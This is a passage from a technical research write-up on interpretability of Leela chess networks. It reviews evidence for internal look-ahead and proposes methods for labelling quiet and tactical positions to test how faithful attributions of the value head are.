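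Another experiment tested whether the network also works out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose entries follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they zeroed everything the rook heads carried out of the move's target square, except along the link to the square the rook would come from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles in which the line continues after the third move, since otherwise there might be nothing more to work out.

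In 60% of those puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Zeroing the heads for other pieces, or the matching heads at a random square, had little effect. The comparison with other pieces is more convincing, because a random square may be far from the squares that matter in the puzzle. That comparison suggests that the network uses information about what a rook would do on a square the rook has not reached.

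### Reading the future move with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues built one to find the third move's target square, with the same structure as an attention entry. For every square y it computes

score(y) = h(y) · A · h(t) + c

where h(y) is the list of activations on square y, h(t) is the list on the first move's target square, and training sets the matrix A and the constant c. The probe chooses the square with the highest score. On puzzles that it had not seen in training, it was right 92% of the time with activations from after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights, a probe with the same structure was right only 15% of the time, so the probe could not have worked out most of the answers by itself.

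Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solves and in which each step has one clearly best move. This selection made it possible for the probe to score highly. If the opponent had several good replies, the third move could depend on which one the opponent chose, and no probe could predict it reliably.

A probe also can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) could read the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves) from the activations, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from those of the player's own moves. The probe result is therefore best read as support for the patching and ablation results.

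### Longer lines and other kinds of puzzle

Cruz examined the same network and grouped the puzzles by where successive moves land. In a puzzle labeled 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the mate on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. The grouping shows how much Jenner and colleagues' results depended on the kind of tactic.

| Puzzle type | Where the moves land | Heads with a strong effect when patched |
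|---|---|---|
| 111 | All three on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 112 | Reply on the first move's square, third move elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 122 | Reply elsewhere, third move on the reply's square | None |
| 123 | Three different squares | None |

Patching L12H12 in the 112 puzzle group lowered the log odds by 0.73, the largest effect of any head in any of the four groups. Some heads also behaved differently depending on whether the line ended in checkmate. These results show no single look-ahead circuit that handles every tactic, though information in the 122 and 123 groups could still travel through many heads that each contribute a little.

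The effects extend beyond the third move. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's target square lowered the log odds of the right first move. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, in which the player gives up a piece twice and the fifth move lands on a new square. It was moderate in 11234 puzzles and weak in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square of the opponent's previous move. Similar differences appear for the third and seventh moves, so Cruz suggests that the network may handle all three similarly. In a set of seven-move puzzles, a probe's accuracy fell with each later move. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low but still better than on a random network, so that move may be near the limit of what the network can represent.

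Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with an alternative line, and altered the squares that mattered to one of the two lines. The network then often switched to the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network keeps more than one line available and compares them, although a network with a separate learned pattern for each line could behave the same way.

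### Right moves that the last layers override

The experiments so far mostly used puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied what happens when it fails. They used a logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They switched off every attention and feed-forward update after that layer and passed the result through the policy head. The moves chosen this way became much stronger towards the final layers. In a tournament between layers, layer 10 was rated 1,082 and the full network 2,268.

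The failures are the 8,648 puzzles described earlier, called "forgotten" because an earlier layer had found the right move. Most (87.3%) involve a sacrifice. The right move is usually a check or a capture, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a move that was neither forcing nor a capture. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it.

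Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead experiments on these failures. A probe identified the third move's target square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching that square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. This was true in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

One experiment tested whether the earlier layers needed this information. It used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. It removed the attention entry that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's, first in L12H12 alone and then also in L13H3, a head identified by Cruz.

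| Entries set to zero | Right move loses first place | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-to-first entry in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Largest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Third-to-first entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Largest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

Cutting the second head raises the share from 29.9% to 44.4%, so the two heads are partly redundant, and testing L12H12 alone would have underestimated the role of look-ahead. In the remaining puzzles, the information may have traveled by other routes, or the network may have found the right move without it. The right move was often only narrowly ahead, with a median probability of 39%, which helps explain why even the control cuts sometimes displaced it.

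Sandmann and colleagues trace the failures to a learned preference for safe play. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of moves would change a chess concept such as king safety:

concept preference = Σ P(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)], summed over all legal moves m

where P(m) is the probability of move m and c is the matching term in Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. The late layers gave more weight to moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and less to moves that create threats. To test whether this shift caused the failures, they pushed the activations the other way. At layer 13, they added a fixed list of numbers to every square, chosen to reduce the preference for stopping threats. This technique, steering, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had played no part in choosing the setting.

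On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and to miss 129 it had previously solved. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to recover, so steering must do more than stop later layers from overriding a correct move. It may make the network more likely to play forcing moves in general, which usually helps in puzzles because the right move is often forcing.

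A network can represent a winning line and still produce an output that doesn't reflect it. This finding matters for attribution tests because detecting look-ahead in the middle layers is not enough to show that the output depends on it to any useful degree.

### Tracing a mate in one

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, followed information through a newer Leela network, BT4. They trained simpler modules to approximate each layer's work with a large set of features, only 30 of which are active on a square at a time. Many features have a plain meaning, such as "a pawn of the player to move stands here". They then weakened, removed or copied features in the network and recorded how the move probabilities changed.

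In their main example, White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one, but here it gave the mate a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Three features carry information about the bishop's control of h7 across the board. Cutting the route from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the probability of the mate only to 23.4%, partly because other features can have similar effects. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook covers. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues copied this feature onto h7, which the rook does not protect, and the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

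White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but when Lin and colleagues removed it, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. When they left the pawn in place and switched off only the feature that detects it, the probability rose to 90.6%. Piece removal and component ablation therefore both show that the pawn was lowering the probability of the mating move. An attribution that gave the pawn as a reason for the network's choice of move would be faithful, even though it would make no sense as an explanation of the chess.

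The reason for the pawn's effect is less certain. Lin and colleagues point to a queen-exchange feature that seems to depend on whether the pawn protects the queen. But directly suppressing that feature raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by 63.

### Learned patterns or look-ahead

Pattern recognition could explain much of this evidence without look-ahead. The network may have met many positions in which a piece sacrificed beside a king opens a file for a rook. It could learn the combination as one pattern and store "rook goes here" on the right square without working through the moves. The strong effects in sacrifice puzzles and the absence of an important head in 123 puzzles fit this explanation quite well.

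A head in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, also shows how easily a first result can mislead. Switching it off lowered the raw scores of 100 knight forks by 2.78 on average, so it looked like a fork detector. But switching it off barely changed the scores of forks by pawns (+0.10). On other knight moves, the effect depended on whether the move was good and whether it attacked anything:

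| Knight move | Change in the move's score with the head off |
|---|---|
| Good, creates a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good, creates no new attack | −0.30 |
| Bad, creates a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, creates no new attack | +0.78 |

The head promotes good knight moves and suppresses bad ones, especially those that attack nothing. The fork result was real but came from too narrow a set of moves. L12H12 could likewise have a broader function that resembles look-ahead in sacrifice puzzles. Separating quiet from attacking moves is also different from separating quiet from tactical positions, since a tactical position can offer both kinds of move.

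Part of the disagreement is about what "look-ahead" means. In the sense used here, the network has internal look-ahead if it represents the rook's later arrival on h4 and uses that to choose the knight move, even if it learned the combination as a unit. The stronger claim is that it has a general method for working out lines that were not in its training data.

Several results are hard to explain with patterns that describe only the current board. The attention heads that follow a piece's moves matter at the square where that piece will land, while the heads for other pieces do not. A single entry between two squares matters more than thousands of others in the same head. The effects reach the fifth move, with similar differences between types of puzzle. A large enough collection of patterns could reproduce each of these results, but the patterns would have to include future moves and their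 consequences, which would greatly weaken the original objection.

The evidence for a general look-ahead method is much weaker. Jenner and colleagues do not describe how the network carries out look-ahead, and Cruz found large differences between kinds of puzzle. The network probably represents and uses later moves in many sacrifices, but it is still uncertain whether it does so in most tactical positions.

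Sandmann and colleagues also cite work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) identified planning inside networks that play it and showed that the mechanisms affect what the networks do. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan doesn't have to allow for replies as a line of chess does. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied is also recurrent, so it can apply the same layers repeatedly, while Leela's network uses each of its 15 layers once. These results make learned planning in general more plausible, but they don't show what happens in a chess network's single pass.

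### What the value head uses

The look-ahead experiments by Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues measured the probability of a move. The value head shares the body of the network but uses the final activations differently. It takes 32 numbers from each of the 64 squares, joins them into a list of 2,048, and computes the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from that list.

The policy head can use information on h4 to score the knight move only if the network first moves it to one of that move's two squares, but the value head could read it directly from h4. Cutting the entry in L12H12 might therefore damage the choice of move and leave the value almost unchanged. The information may also still be on h4 after the patching effect there falls late in the network, because the score of the knight move stops depending on h4 at the end regardless of what the square contains.

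Two other findings make direct use of h4 seem less likely. Cruz reports that probes for future moves become much less accurate after the last layer, and suggests that neither head relies much on future moves at that point. In the last layer of BT4, Lin and colleagues found a feature that is active on every square when the predicted value is above 0.8, with a precision of 89.9%. By then, the network may already have turned the results of earlier layers into a general signal that the position is good. Look-ahead in those layers could have contributed to that signal, as could a simple count of the pieces.

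The closest evidence about value comes from an appendix by Sandmann and colleagues. They recorded the value head's output at the start of each puzzle and after the right move. They also averaged its output over all the positions one move ahead, weighted by the policy head's probabilities:

average one move ahead = Σ P(m) · V(after m), summed over all legal moves m

If the value head predicts the result of the network's own play, this average should be close to its direct output.

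| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the start | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw at the start | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss at the start | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Win, average one move ahead | 23.0% | 70.4% |

At the start of a forgotten puzzle, the value head rates a loss as more likely than a win, although the player has a winning move. One move later, its evaluation usually reflects the win, which explains how it can prefer the position after the right move in 97.0% of these puzzles. When both heads fail to detect the same win at the start, their errors are consistent with each other.

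The much higher value at solved puzzles could mean that look-ahead reaches the value head as well as the policy head. But sacrifices are more common in forgotten puzzles, and the player may more often be behind before the tactic begins, so a value head that only counted pieces might also give the two groups different averages. The comparison would be more informative if the solved and forgotten puzzles had the same material.

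The close match between 21.6% and 23.0% also holds only on average over thousands of positions, and the two values can be far apart in individual positions. Sandmann and colleagues give the full probabilities for several forgotten puzzles. The last column below is calculated from them with the formula above.

| Winning idea | Win at the start | Policy probability of the right move | Win after the right move | Win, average one move ahead |
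|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen sacrifice and back-rank mate | 12.3% | 28.7% | 100.0% | 28.9% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins material | 4.5% | 12.1% | 97.9% | 12.5% |
| Queen sacrifice and mate in two | 8.3% | 36.0% | 99.3% | 35.8% |

In all three, the value head's direct output is less than half of the average value one move ahead. The policy head still gives the winning move a substantial probability, but the value output barely reflects the win. These are striking examples chosen for a paper about failures, so they can't show how common such gaps are. They do show that evidence of a tactic in the policy output is a poor guide to the value output in the same position.

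In the back-rank example from the table, White has a forced mate but is losing badly after any other move. A faithful attribution could therefore explain the 12.3% by Black's advantage elsewhere on the board rather than by the mate.

A direct test would repeat the patching experiment and record the value head's output instead of the log odds of a move. If patching h4 lowered the estimate of White's winning chances much more than patching other squares did, that would show that the estimate depends on information about the later rook move. A researcher could also block the information that the rook heads carry out of h4. Blocking only the link from h4 to g6 would be less conclusive, because the value head doesn't need that link.

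### Information on an empty square

In the mate on h4, the most important information in the middle layers is on an empty square. Removing pieces can't test that square, and a list of pieces leaves it out. The same is true of g6, where the knight lands. According to Lin and colleagues, the features behind a move gather on its starting and target squares in the later layers. The target square is empty unless the move is a capture.

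Scoring empty squares solves only part of the problem. It matters that h4 is empty in the input, because a white piece there would stop the rook from using the square. But the middle layers also hold information about the rook's later arrival, which the network has to work out from other parts of the board. A reader couldn't tell which of the two a high input attribution score for h4 reflected.

An empty square is a natural baseline for an occupied one, but there is no equally natural choice of piece to put on an empty square such as h4. A white pawn there would block the rook, while a black pawn would give the rook something to capture and might leave the mate intact.

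Removing a piece can still affect the information on h4 indirectly. Without the knight or the rook, White no longer has this mate, so if the network represented the line correctly, what it stores on h4 should change too. A ranking that puts those two pieces near the top could then get an excellent deletion score and be right about which pieces matter. But the score can't distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition, so a researcher would have to patch h4 inside the network to learn whether the rook's arrival there contributed to the value.

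## Sorting positions into quiet and tactical

Comparing attributions on quiet and tactical positions requires a rule for telling the two apart. A researcher can compare a position's static evaluation with the result of a search, look for positions that a strong network handles well and a weak one doesn't, or test whether a particular network's output depends on future moves. These methods measure different things, so they often classify the same position differently.

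### Quiescence search

Suppose an engine searches a fixed number of moves ahead, and the last of those moves wins a pawn. If the opponent can then take a rook, the engine will overrate the line because its search stopped one move too early. Engines reduce this problem, called the horizon effect, with quiescence search, which continues from the end of each line until the position is quiet.

Netlib's *Quiescence Searching* describes the procedure as a choice. The player to move can accept the static evaluation or try to improve on it with a tactical move, such as a capture, a promotion or certain checks. If E(x) is the static evaluation for the player to move, then

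quiesce(x) = the larger of E(x) and the best value of −quiesce(x after m), over all tactical moves m

The minus sign is there because a position worth +100 to one player is worth −100 to the other.

Suppose E is 0 and White's only tactical move is to take an undefended rook. The capture wins 500 centipawns, so quiesce(x) is 500 and the position isn't quiet. Now suppose White's only tactical move is to take a defended pawn with the queen. White would win 100 centipawns and then lose 900, for a total of −800. White does better to accept the static evaluation, so quiesce(x) stays at 0 and the position is quiet. A rule that rejected every position with an available capture would wrongly reject this one.

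Such a rule also labels some positions quiet when they aren't. Suppose White has a king on g1 and a pawn on a4, Black has only a king on h8, and it is White's turn. White has no capture or check, but the pawn will promote before Black's king can reach it. A material count puts White one pawn ahead, although White will soon have a queen.

Quiescence search can fail too, because accepting the static evaluation, which programmers call standing pat, assumes that the player has some move at least as good as doing nothing. A player in check may have no good answer to the threat, so the Chessprogramming wiki's *Quiescence Search* rules out standing pat in check and has the engine search every legal reply. The wiki also notes that the assumption fails in zugzwang, where every move makes things worse. If the player isn't in check and has no useful capture, quiescence search returns the static evaluation,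 so a lost position can pass as quiet.

### The search gap and the NNUE dataset filter

Tan and Watkinson Medina use quiescence search as part of their filter for Chinese chess. A position counts as quiet if it meets three conditions:

- no king is in check;
- the static evaluation is within 60 centipawns of the quiescence search;
- the static evaluation is within 70 centipawns of a negamax search.

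In a negamax search, each player chooses the best of all legal moves, not only the tactical ones, so the search can catch tactics that start without a capture. In one example, a knight forks a king and a rook, the king moves away, and the knight takes the rook. A quiescence search that tries only captures would miss this because the fork captures nothing.

Tan and Watkinson Medina took positions from 44,000 grandmaster games and 30,000 games between engines, played every legal move from each, and applied the filter to the results. They chose the two margins by testing but don't report how other values performed. They wanted to train a stronger engine, and the best margins for that may not be the best for separating quiet positions from tactical ones.

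The filter also defines only quiet positions. A position with a gap of 61 centipawns or a harmless check fails the filter but isn't necessarily tactical. A study of attributions could require a much larger gap for the tactical group, such as 300 centipawns, and leave out the positions in between.

Some developers use a filter that takes less computation because it needs no search. In the forum thread *NNUE*, one of them recommends a training option that skips captures and positions where the king is in check. This option would keep the back-rank mate position, because White's winning move is not a capture and neither king is in check before it. The rule that Press and Golubev used for their quiet endpoints also keeps this position.

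### How the label depends on the engine

The search gap depends on how far the engine searches. With the pawn on a4, a search of six moves ends with the pawn on a7 and White still one pawn ahead on material. A seventh move turns the pawn into a queen, so the gap jumps from 0 to 800 centipawns. Tan and Watkinson Medina don't give the depth of their negamax search, so readers can't reproduce their labels exactly from the margins alone.

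Searching deeper doesn't fully solve this. A post in the forum thread *Games for Training NNUE* suggests collecting positions whose evaluation changes drastically when an engine searches to depth 20 instead of 15. Many of these positions could pass as quiet at depth 15.

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's full engine on the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, in which an intermediate layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. They counted how often the engine played the right move at different limits on search size.

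| Search limit (nodes) | Right move played |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The figure for one node is zero because of how the puzzles were selected. The results are for moves rather than values, but an engine that plays the wrong move has usually not found the win. A search gap based on eight nodes would therefore probably miss the tactic in nearly half of these puzzles.

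A separate engine is a safer source of labels than a search that relies on the network under test, because such a search can repeat the network's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues also ran a search with the settings used to generate Leela's training data, and it favored a wrong move in 49 of the puzzles. In most of those, the value head rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search spent little time on that move.

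The choice of static evaluation matters just as much. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) defines a noisy position as one whose value static rules can't estimate reliably, for example because of threats. By this definition, a position can be noisy for one set of rules and quiet for a better one. If a value network gives White a 0.95 chance of winning in the back-rank position and a search raises this to 1, the network's own gap is only 0.05. The position then looks quiet because the network already handles the tactic well.

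The labels should come from an evaluation too simple to detect tactics, such as a material count, and the search should use the same count at the end of each line. Any gap between the initial count and the search result then comes from the moves played, not from better judgment of the final position. Tan and Watkinson Medina's main experiment comes close to this, since it starts from an evaluation that only adds up a value for each piece based on its square. The network's own gap is still worth recording because it shows whether the network missed the tactic.

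The margins also need to suit the scale of the output. The formula Spinnato uses to convert centipawns into winning chances turns a gap of 60 centipawns into a difference of 0.055 in a level position, but only 0.007 when White is already 900 centipawns ahead. If the attributions explain a chance of winning, the gap should be measured in winning chances too.

### A strong network against a weak one

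Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a network would find hard to solve without look-ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each puzzle, one move keeps the player's advantage, and the principal variation is at least three moves long. They then compared Leela's network with Little Demon 2, a network with only 390,000 parameters, and kept the puzzles that met these conditions:

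| Moves in the principal variation | Network | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| Every move by the player | Little Demon 2 | At most 10% |
| Every move by the player | Leela | At least 50% |
| The opponent's first reply | Little Demon 2 | At least 50% |

The 10% limit removes puzzles that a small network can solve, probably from simple patterns. Puzzles where Leela doesn't find the moves are also excluded, because there would be little reason to expect it to represent the right line. The condition on the reply makes the third move predictable, which was necessary for the probe experiments. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original collection.

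Jenner and colleagues wanted a measure of what is difficult for networks, so they did not use the difficulty ratings that Lichess calculates from human attempts. They set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve later results.

The filter favors sacrifices, which is why the share of puzzles where the reply lands on the first move's square rises from 47% to 83%. These percentages imply that about 4.4% of such puzzles passed the filter, compared with 0.8% of the others. A small network may rate a sacrifice poorly simply because it loses a piece. Researchers who want to study tactics in general could correct for the excess of sacrifices by sampling puzzles with and without a shared square in their original proportions.

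The filter also leaves out tactics that both networks solve and tactics that Leela misses. It doesn't provide a quiet group for comparison, because a position on which the networks agree may be quiet or contain an easy tactic. When they disagree, the larger network may only have better strategic judgment, which would also help it in quiet positions.

### A version for value networks

The filter checks only the moves, so these puzzles need further checking before they can be used to test a value head. Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same filter, yet on their solved puzzles the value head's estimate of the winning chance rose by an average of about 26 percentage points after the correct move was played. In many of these puzzles, the policy head picks the winning move, but the value head underestimates the winning chance before that move is played.

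A filter for values would need a weak value network, a strong one and a reliable result for each position from a deep search. A move is either right or wrong, but a value can be wrong by any amount, so the researcher also has to decide how large an error counts. On a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win), a reasonable starting point might be:

- at the start, the strong network is within 0.10 of the searched value;
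- at the start, the weak network is wrong by at least 0.30;
- at the end of the principal variation, the weak network is within 0.10 of the searched value.

The last condition matters because a weak network can misjudge a position for reasons unrelated to tactics. If it evaluates the position as winning once the moves have been played, its error at the start more likely comes from not accounting for those moves. For the quiet group, both networks should be accurate at the start and the search gap should be small.

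### Testing one network for dependence on future moves

To find out how the network under test arrives at its value, a researcher needs the value-head patching test described earlier, because neither a search gap nor a disagreement between networks shows this. A position is look-ahead-dependent for this network if patching the squares of future moves changes the value more than patching other squares does.

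The researcher could adapt the rule that Sandmann and colleagues used for moves, which required patching the third move's square to have a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. Under this rule, about 5% of positions would pass even if the third move's square were no more important than a random one. Random squares are also an easy comparison, because many are far from the pieces involved. A stricter test would use squares near those pieces, or squares where a piece would land in a plausible but inferior line.

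For a value network, the first move's target square should count as well. Unlike the policy head, the value head is not built to depend on this square more than on others. Including it also allows tests on mate-in-one positions, which have no third move.

Patching requires a slightly altered board, and the choice of alteration can affect the result decisively. Jenner and colleagues generated candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but lowered the move's log odds in the weak network by no more than 0.2. They also rejected boards that made Leela's value much better for the player, since there was often another very good move on these boards. In a test of values, the alteration should instead change the strong network's value considerably and the weak network's value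 very little.

Many positions have no usable alteration. Sandmann and colleagues found one for 86.3% of the forgotten puzzles and 87.6% of the solved ones. They then dropped more puzzles because the squares they wanted to compare overlapped, which left about 65% of the forgotten puzzles and 51% of the solved ones to test. The untested positions have no label, and a researcher should not count them as independent of look-ahead.

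A negative result is also hard to interpret. Cruz warns that patching may miss information spread across many parts of the network. Similarly, if a position has two winning lines, the value may stay high when patching disrupts only one.

In quiet positions, it is often unclear which squares to patch, because both players may have several equally good moves. The researcher could patch squares from the engine's leading lines, but should then patch the same number in tactical positions, because patching more squares in one group would give more chances to find an effect there.

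A positive result has limits too, since Cruz acknowledges that such results can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### Why the labels must be independent of the attributions

If a researcher called a position look-ahead-dependent whenever an attribution method gave high scores to the pieces in the winning line, the attributions in that group would match the line by design. Every position where the method missed a line that the network used would go into the other group, so comparing the groups would hide the failures the test is meant to detect.

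The altered boards create a less obvious overlap. If the alteration removes a pawn, the position qualifies only because removing that one piece has a large effect, so a ranking that puts the pawn first will tend to get a good deletion score. Positions where either of two pieces is enough to win are more likely to drop out, because removing only one changes little. This selection would favor attributions based on removing one piece at a time and make the deletion test look more reliable than it is.

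Researchers can reduce the overlap by using only added pawns and moved pieces for the labels. Some overlap would remain, because moving a piece also empties its original square. It also helps to finalize the labels before computing any attributions and to report how many positions had no usable alteration.

The label applies only to the network the researcher patched. If a small network learned to copy Leela's values, a search gap computed from a material count would be the same for both networks, but the small network might depend on future moves in different positions, or in none.

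### Combining the search gap with the patching result

A study can use both the search gap and the patching result, because the first describes the position and the second describes the network. Nobody appears to have measured the patching result for a value head, so the examples below show where positions would belong if the network handled them as described.

| | Value does not depend on future-move squares | Value depends on future-move squares |
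|---|---|---|
| Search barely changes the simple evaluation | White is a rook and a pawn ahead, and nothing is under attack | White slowly moves a knight to a strong square |
| Search changes the simple evaluation a lot | White has a back-rank mate, which the network recognizes from a familiar pattern | White gives up a knight on g6 and mates with a rook on h4 |

In the slow-plan example, White's knight goes from f3 through d2, f1 and e3 to d5, where no black pawn can drive it away. A search may find little change because the plan wins no material, but the network may still rate White's position higher because it represents the knight's arrival on d5. That arrival is the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, which is near the limit of what Cruz could detect in Leela. The network could instead have learned that a knight near such a square is usually good, in which case the position would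 belong in the left column.

The back-rank mate is in the left column because a network can recognize it without look-ahead. But the position would fall in the same cell for a network that misses the mate and only counts pieces. The network's own search gap separates these cases, since it is small if the network recognizes the mate and large if it doesn't. The two cases should not be pooled, because the value depends on several pieces jointly in the first and may be close to a sum of piece values in the second.

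Forgotten puzzles are harder to place. A deep search shows that the player is winning, so these puzzles belong in the bottom row. In most of the ones Sandmann and colleagues could test, the probability of the right move depended on the third move's square, but this does not show that the value also depended on it. In one back-rank example, the value head gives the player only a 12.3% chance of winning, although the player has a forced mate.

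A fixed cut-off could also miss the effect, because patching can't lower a winning chance of 12.3% by more than 12.3 percentage points. Log odds would be more suitable. Sandmann and colleagues made a similar change when choosing altered boards for forgotten puzzles. Because the right move already had a low probability, they required its log odds to fall by at least 1 instead of requiring its probability to fall below 10%.

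For these puzzles, the average winning chance one move ahead is 23.0%, close to the value head's direct output. The right move accounts for 12.8 percentage points of that, or 56%. If the direct output depends on the winning line to the same extent, blocking information about that line should cut the winning chance by about half. If the value hardly changes, these puzzles probably belong in the left column, even though the policy head uses look-ahead. Until someone runs this test, researchers should treat forgotten puzzles as a separate group.

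## Comparing faithfulness scores across the two kinds of position

This experiment would show whether deletion and insertion tests work as well on tactical positions as on quiet ones. It combines published methods but has not been run, and the only scores given here come from a worked example.

The researcher applies the same attribution methods and tests to matched pairs of nearly identical positions, one quiet and one tactical. Comparing a set of puzzles with a set of ordinary positions wouldn't be enough, because the puzzles would contain more sacrifices and more lopsided results, and either could change the scores. Matching the positions avoids much of this problem.

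### Making the pairs

The recipe that Jenner and colleagues used to alter boards for activation patching is a good starting point. It makes one small change at a time, which gives a few hundred candidates for a typical position, and keeps boards on which Leela's probability for the old best move falls below 10% while the weak network hardly reacts. Leela's winning chance minus its losing chance may rise by at most 0.1. From the boards that passed, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

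JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M), where M = ½ · (P + Q)

P and Q are the move probabilities before and after the change, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The recipe needs some changes for matched pairs. It ensures that the old best move has become bad, but the altered board may contain a different tactic, so the researcher should also require a small search gap on the quiet board and a large one on the tactical board. The conditions should also use values instead of move probabilities. For example, they could require the strong network's value to change by at least 0.30 and the weak network's by at most 0.10. The researcher can then use the same divergence to compare the weak network's probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

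The simplest pair is the back-rank position with Black's pawn on h7 or h6. The original procedure can't produce it, because Jenner and colleagues left out pawn moves to keep the number of candidates manageable. Even with pawn moves added, the pair might fail the original conditions. With the pawn on h6, White is losing whatever it plays, so Leela may still give the rook check on e8 a probability above 10%. A weak network may also have learned this common mate well enough to respond to the change. The pair is useful for checking the method, but the main evidence should come from less familiar tactics.

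Moving a piece is a better edit than adding or removing one, because it leaves material and the number of pieces unchanged. Legal play can also produce similar boards, as Press and Golubev show. Each of their nearby negatives matches a good continuation except in the last two moves, and neither ending contains a capture or promotion. A researcher could look for a pair of such endings where only one allows a tactic. The two boards would usually differ in the placement of more than one piece, but they would probably resemble the network's training positions more than edited boards do.

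The network's input must also suit altered boards. Jenner and colleagues tried filling in Leela's record of earlier positions with zeros, copies of the current board or an invented history. This usually made little difference to the output but sometimes changed it a lot. They therefore fine-tuned the network to work without the history, and it played as well as before. A study of values should check the value head too, since they tested the network's play.

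### Value, material and number of pieces

Editing out a tactic usually changes the value too, so the two boards in a pair seldom have the same starting value. The design therefore needs a third board, a quiet position from another game that matches the tactical board in value, side to move, material, number of pieces and game phase. Comparing the tactical board with its edited version controls for the layout of the pieces, and comparing it with the third board controls for the value. A difference that appears in both comparisons is more likely to come from the tactic.

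Equal values matter because of saturation. Near 0 or 1, a winning chance can't move much in one direction. Suppose that removing a piece lowers the log odds of winning by 1:

| Winning chance before | Winning chance after | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Tactical positions often start with a value near 1 because one side has a forced win. The value may then fall slowly as pieces are removed, which raises the deletion score and makes the attribution look worse. Using positions with starting values between about 0.25 and 0.75 would avoid most of this distortion. Press and Golubev used a similar restriction, with starting positions that had a winning chance of roughly 57% to 61%.

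This range excludes most mates, so the main test would have to use smaller tactics, such as those that win a pawn. A second analysis could include mates by measuring log odds, which don't level off. However, log odds exaggerate differences at the extremes. A change from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises them by 2.3, although the game is practically won in both cases.

The number of pieces affects the scores too. In the four-piece example from earlier, a ranking that starts with a necessary piece has a deletion score of 0.544 under the joint rule. If the board had 14 pieces, of which three were still necessary, the score would be 0.513. Some of this dependence disappears if the researcher rescales the score between the average of random rankings and the best possible ranking:

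rescaled deletion = (random average − score) / (random average − best score)

The rescaled score is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a typical random one. The flawed ranking a, d, b, c gets 0.54 under the additive rule. Under the joint rule it gets 1, because its deletion score is the same as a perfect ranking's and rescaling can't separate the two.

When a position has few removable pieces, the researcher can find the best ranking exactly. Eight pieces give 256 possible boards, and 14 give 16,384. The network evaluates each board once, and a program finds the removal order with the smallest area.

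Comparing a method with random rankings is also a useful check on its own. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports that two established methods, SHAP and MAPLE, had average insertion scores below the random baseline. A method that scores below random on tactical positions shouldn't count as even weakly faithful on that test for those positions.

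### Legal and familiar boards

The side to move must stay the same in every test. Leela's input labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's, rather than White's or Black's, and rotates the board to match, so changing whose turn it is would alter almost the whole input. Spinnato's repair for illegal boards, which gives the other side the move, would therefore be a poor choice here. *PAWN* (2026), which values pieces by removing them one at a time, skips any piece whose removal makes the position illegal. The same rule would work for deletion tests if the researcher reported how many boards it excluded from each group.

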